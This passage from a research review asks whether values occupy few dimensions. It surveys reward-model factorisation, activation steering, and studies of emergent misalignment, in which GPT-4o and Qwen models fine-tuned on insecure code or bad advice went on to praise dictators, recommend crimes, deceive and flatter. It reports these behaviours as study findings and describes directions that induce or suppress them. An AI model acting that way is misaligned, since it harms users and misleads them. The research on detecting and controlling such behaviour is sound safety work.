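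For example, we can replace detail and warmth with their sum and their difference, so that answer A scores 4 and 2. Ana's weights become 0.5 and 0.3, and her reward for A is 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.6, as before. Ben's weights become 0.5 and −0.3, and his reward is still 1.4. Ana and Ben disagree about both detail and warmth in the original description, but in the new one they agree about the sum and disagree only about the difference. Both descriptions give the same rewards, so we couldn't tell from any record of their choices which one is right.

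LoRe doesn't allow negative weights, which rules out this change but not others. For example, we could use Ana's whole reward as one component and Ben's as the other. Ana's weights would then be 1 and 0, Ben's would be 0 and 1, and anyone whose tastes lie between theirs would have a mixture of the two. Shenfeld and colleagues' factorisation isn't unique either. They penalise large weights to make training more stable, but the penalty doesn't identify which components are values.

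Rotation doesn't affect a person's total reward or the shared direction, so Eldagla and colleagues base their conclusions on those. But even the shared direction is hard to interpret. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write pairs of answers that differed in a single quality, such as confidence, and used the average difference in features as the direction for that quality. They compared the shared direction with 11 of these using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The closest match was confidence, at only 0.08. The directions also depended on which model wrote the answers. When a second model was given the same prompts for six of the qualities, its direction for repetition pointed partly the opposite way from Claude's, with a cosine of −0.25.

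The shared direction isn't common to people in general either. The direction learned from PRISM predicted 59.8% of choices in Community Alignment, compared with 63.6% for the original reward model. Even within one dataset, different directions can predict choices almost equally well. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment annotators into two halves and learned a direction from each. The cosine between the two directions was only 0.37, but they predicted 67.0% and 67.2% of the second half's choices.

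## Single directions for good and bad inside language models

The shared direction that Eldagla and colleagues fitted to people's choices was hard to interpret. Other researchers start from a behaviour, such as giving malicious advice, and look for a direction inside a language model that produces it. In several experiments, adjusting one or a few directions could increase or reduce a wide range of bad behaviour, which might mean that morality has few dimensions.

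### How researchers test a direction

As a language model reads text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B model, each list has 5,120 numbers. A direction is a fixed pattern across the list, and the projection measures how strongly the activations follow that pattern. With two numbers instead of 5,120, activations of (3, 1) have a projection of 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6 onto the direction (0.6, 0.8).

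Researchers often find a behaviour's direction as Eldagla and colleagues found the one for confidence, from the average difference between contrasting responses. The result might only accompany the behaviour, or reflect a difference in style, so they intervene to see whether it has any effect:

- **Steering** adds a multiple of the direction. Adding five times the direction in the example changes the activations to (6, 5) and raises the projection to 7.6.
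- **Ablation** subtracts the part that lies along the direction. This leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has a projection of zero.
- **Patching** replaces some of one model's activations with those that another model computed for the same text.

If steering a harmless model along a direction makes it malicious, and steering it equally strongly along a random direction has no effect, then the first direction can cause the malicious behaviour. The model may still have other ways of producing it.

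### From insecure code to praise for dictators

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about things unrelated to code, an effect the team called emergent misalignment (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the team had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 it had registered in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the team presented the same code as material for a security course.

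Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that training data other than bad code can also cause broad misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. The model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

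The team then used a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features, each with its own direction. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after the bad training, steered the original model with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. They named the most effective one the "toxic persona". Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

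Nadaf looked for such a structure before any bad training had taken place. He had Qwen2.5-14B read identical responses twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the same speaker as careful. For each of four subjects, he summarised the differences in activations with four directions. The four sets overlapped about 650 times more than random ones would. He then tested the resulting subspace:

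| Model | Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | none | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | subspace removed throughout training | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | random subspace removed throughout training | 27.5% |
| Never fine-tuned on bad advice | subspace added | up to 45.4% |

This is strong evidence that a small subspace matters, at least in one model. But removing the subspace after training, rather than during it, eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. Removing it during training also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the intervention may have removed the model's ability to imitate any reckless speaker. Nadaf also did not reproduce the original contrast in the answers of his own fine-tuned models, because those trained on "educational" insecure code gave misaligned answers at least as often as those trained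 on the plain version.

### Whether it is the same direction each time

If models have one general direction for evil, different kinds of bad training should all use it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) compared three versions of a smaller Qwen model, fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice. It ranked 368 attention heads, the components that move information between words, by how much each pushed the activations towards misalignment. The same three heads ranked in the top five for all three versions. Restoring the original model's output at each version's top five heads cut misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. However, the test used only nine questions.

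All three datasets consist of advice, however, and Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the similarity between misalignment directions depends on the type of training data. Anna Soligo and colleagues had earlier reported that these directions were nearly parallel across different fine-tuned models, with cosines mostly above 0.8. In the model Olmo, Li and colleagues found a cosine of 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code.

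They also ablated these directions in an Olmo model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Ablating the direction found in that model reduced its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%. Ablating the direction from the insecure-code model increased them to 15.28%, which is hard to explain if both directions represent the same general evil.

Misalignment also spreads unevenly. Li and colleagues measured how close each test question was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. The closer the question, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. They found no consistent pattern of this kind when they instead told the original models to be evil. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also reports uneven effects that a model's activations before fine-tuning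 partly predict.

A different way to count dimensions is to measure many kinds of bad behaviour and see whether they increase together. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and tested all 104 results for eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. One principal component explained 77.5% of the variation, a second, mainly deception, explained 9.8%, and a third, mainly help with weapons of mass destruction, explained 4.1%. They summarise such shares as an effective number of dimensions, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares:

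1 / (0.775² + 0.098² + 0.041² + …) ≈ 1.63

Eight unrelated behaviours with equal shares would give 8.

The team calculated the figure of 1.63 after subtracting each dataset's average, which left only the differences between models fine-tuned on the same data. Some models change far more than others. Ministral-3-14B got much worse on most of the behaviours, while Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed. The first component therefore mainly reflects that some models are easier to corrupt than others, which could be true even if each behaviour had its own mechanism. A single number also misses some differences between models. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on Betley's eight questions, 68% differed substantially on at least one of the eight behaviours.

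*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment depended heavily on minor properties of the training data, such as response length, and found limited evidence for a stable internal signature.

### What preference training changes

Chaudhury (2025) argues in *Alignment is Localized* that good training uses few directions. This claim needs its own evidence, because bad training might use few directions even if good training needs many. He compared Meta's Llama-3.2-1B before and after the company trained it to act as an assistant, using 80 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. For each pair, he measured how much more likely the model was to produce the response people had preferred than the other one. He then patched the trained model's activations into the original, one layer at a time, and found that the middle layers had the largest effect.

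At one of these layers, he patched in only the four largest components of the trained model's activations. They contained about 15% of the variance but raised the measure by 161.6 on average, compared with 160.3 for the full activations.

This result is weaker evidence for low-dimensional values than it seems. The four components describe how the trained model's activations vary in general, not how training changed them, so they may carry information about grammar or subject matter as well as preferences. Chaudhury describes the training as supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to follow instructions of every kind, so the effect may have little to do with values in particular. He also lists a "variance ratio" of 0.986 for the same four components without explaining how it fits with the 15%. He tested only one small model.

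Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models and trained four base models on 49 of them, one value at a time, using two training methods. They tested each trained model on scenarios in which two of the 66 values recommend different actions. The score for each pair of values measures how much training on one changes the rate at which a model acts on the other. A rise is measured as a share of the gap between the starting rate and 100%, and a fall as a share of the starting rate. If training on kindness raises the rate at which a model acts honestly from 60% to 80%, the score is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. If the rate falls to 30%, the score is −0.3 / 0.6 = −0.5.

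To try to predict these scores before training, the team computed a direction for each value in the same way, from responses that support it and responses that oppose it. The similarity between two values' directions had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the scores, compared with 0.05 for the similarity between their written descriptions. The highest correlation a similarity measure could reach was about 0.89, because similarity is symmetric, while training on kindness may affect honesty more than training on honesty affects kindness. How a model applies a value therefore predicts the scores much better than how people define it, but it leaves most of the pattern unexplained.

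The study's design could hardly have detected a general direction for goodness. Both actions in each scenario serve some good value, so becoming better in every way would not obviously make a model switch from one to the other. The study did detect structure that a single good–bad scale leaves out, and this structure was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.84 between their tables of similarities.

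Liu and colleagues also sorted 266 values that Claude had expressed in conversations into four clusters: attunement to people's feelings, rigour, stewardship of society and integrity. Four clusters aren't the same as four dimensions, because the clusters could lie along a single line, and the values within each could differ in dozens of ways.

### One direction for "elephant"

A commenter on Zarncke's post about the low-dimensional bottleneck cites emergent misalignment as evidence for Zarncke's view. The commenter argues that if one or a few directions link bad code, false medical advice and support for Hitler, then a model's understanding of morality must occupy an extremely small subspace, and the morality in its training text presumably has a similarly simple structure. The commenter also hopes for "emergent alignment", in which training a model to be good in many respects makes it good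 in others.

Another commenter replies that the direction shows only where the model's current thoughts fall on a scale of goodness the model has already learned. A model probably has one or a few directions for "elephant" too, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien who had never heard of them by sending a single 16-bit number.

The difference in size between a direction and the whole model supports the objection. A direction in Qwen2.5-14B consists of 5,120 numbers, which take up about 10 kilobytes at 16 bits each. The model's 14 billion parameters take up about 28 gigabytes, nearly three million times as much. The direction would be useless without those parameters, because only they determine what its numbers mean.

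The first commenter largely accepts this and says the content of goodness lies in the weights that the direction activates, which connect it to everything else the model represents. Nobody in the exchange knows what share of the weights these are. The commenter also suspects the general direction is only the first principal component of our judgements about actions. Further components would capture subtler and partly opposing ideas of goodness, and the commenter guesses that fewer than ten would explain most of the variation.

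The objection is right about description length, but a learner that already has the concepts needs much less information. Someone with GPT-4o and the autoencoder could pick out the toxic persona from 2.1 million features with about 21 bits, since 2²¹ is roughly 2.1 million. This may be why narrow training has such broad effects. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, which gave the model only a score for each answer. They suggest that general misalignment is "easy to specify" because the model already represents it. Training on about 200 harmless examples reversed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

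Pointing a model towards goodness in general might be just as easy, but the evidence for emergent alignment is mixed. Liu and colleagues cite one study in which training on particular good traits improved behaviour broadly, and another in which training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic and less accurate.

### From models to people

The directions probably reflect how people write about good and bad characters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text associated with the features that control misalignment, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Villains in stories are often cruel, dishonest and power-hungry, so linking these traits helps a model predict such stories. Real programmers who write insecure code don't usually admire dictators, so the link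 may reflect stereotypes in the text more than the values of the people who wrote it.

Even a direction that matched people's judgements perfectly would cover only part of what a value learner needs. It could separate sound medical advice from dangerous advice, but it might give the same score to a blunt truth and a tactful half-answer.

None of these experiments measured how people form values or trade them off. Researchers could test the commenter's guess about ten components directly on people by asking a large sample to judge thousands of varied actions, including many in which good values conflict. They could then check how many of a model's directions they need to predict the judgements, and whether directions chosen on one set of actions also predict judgements of another.
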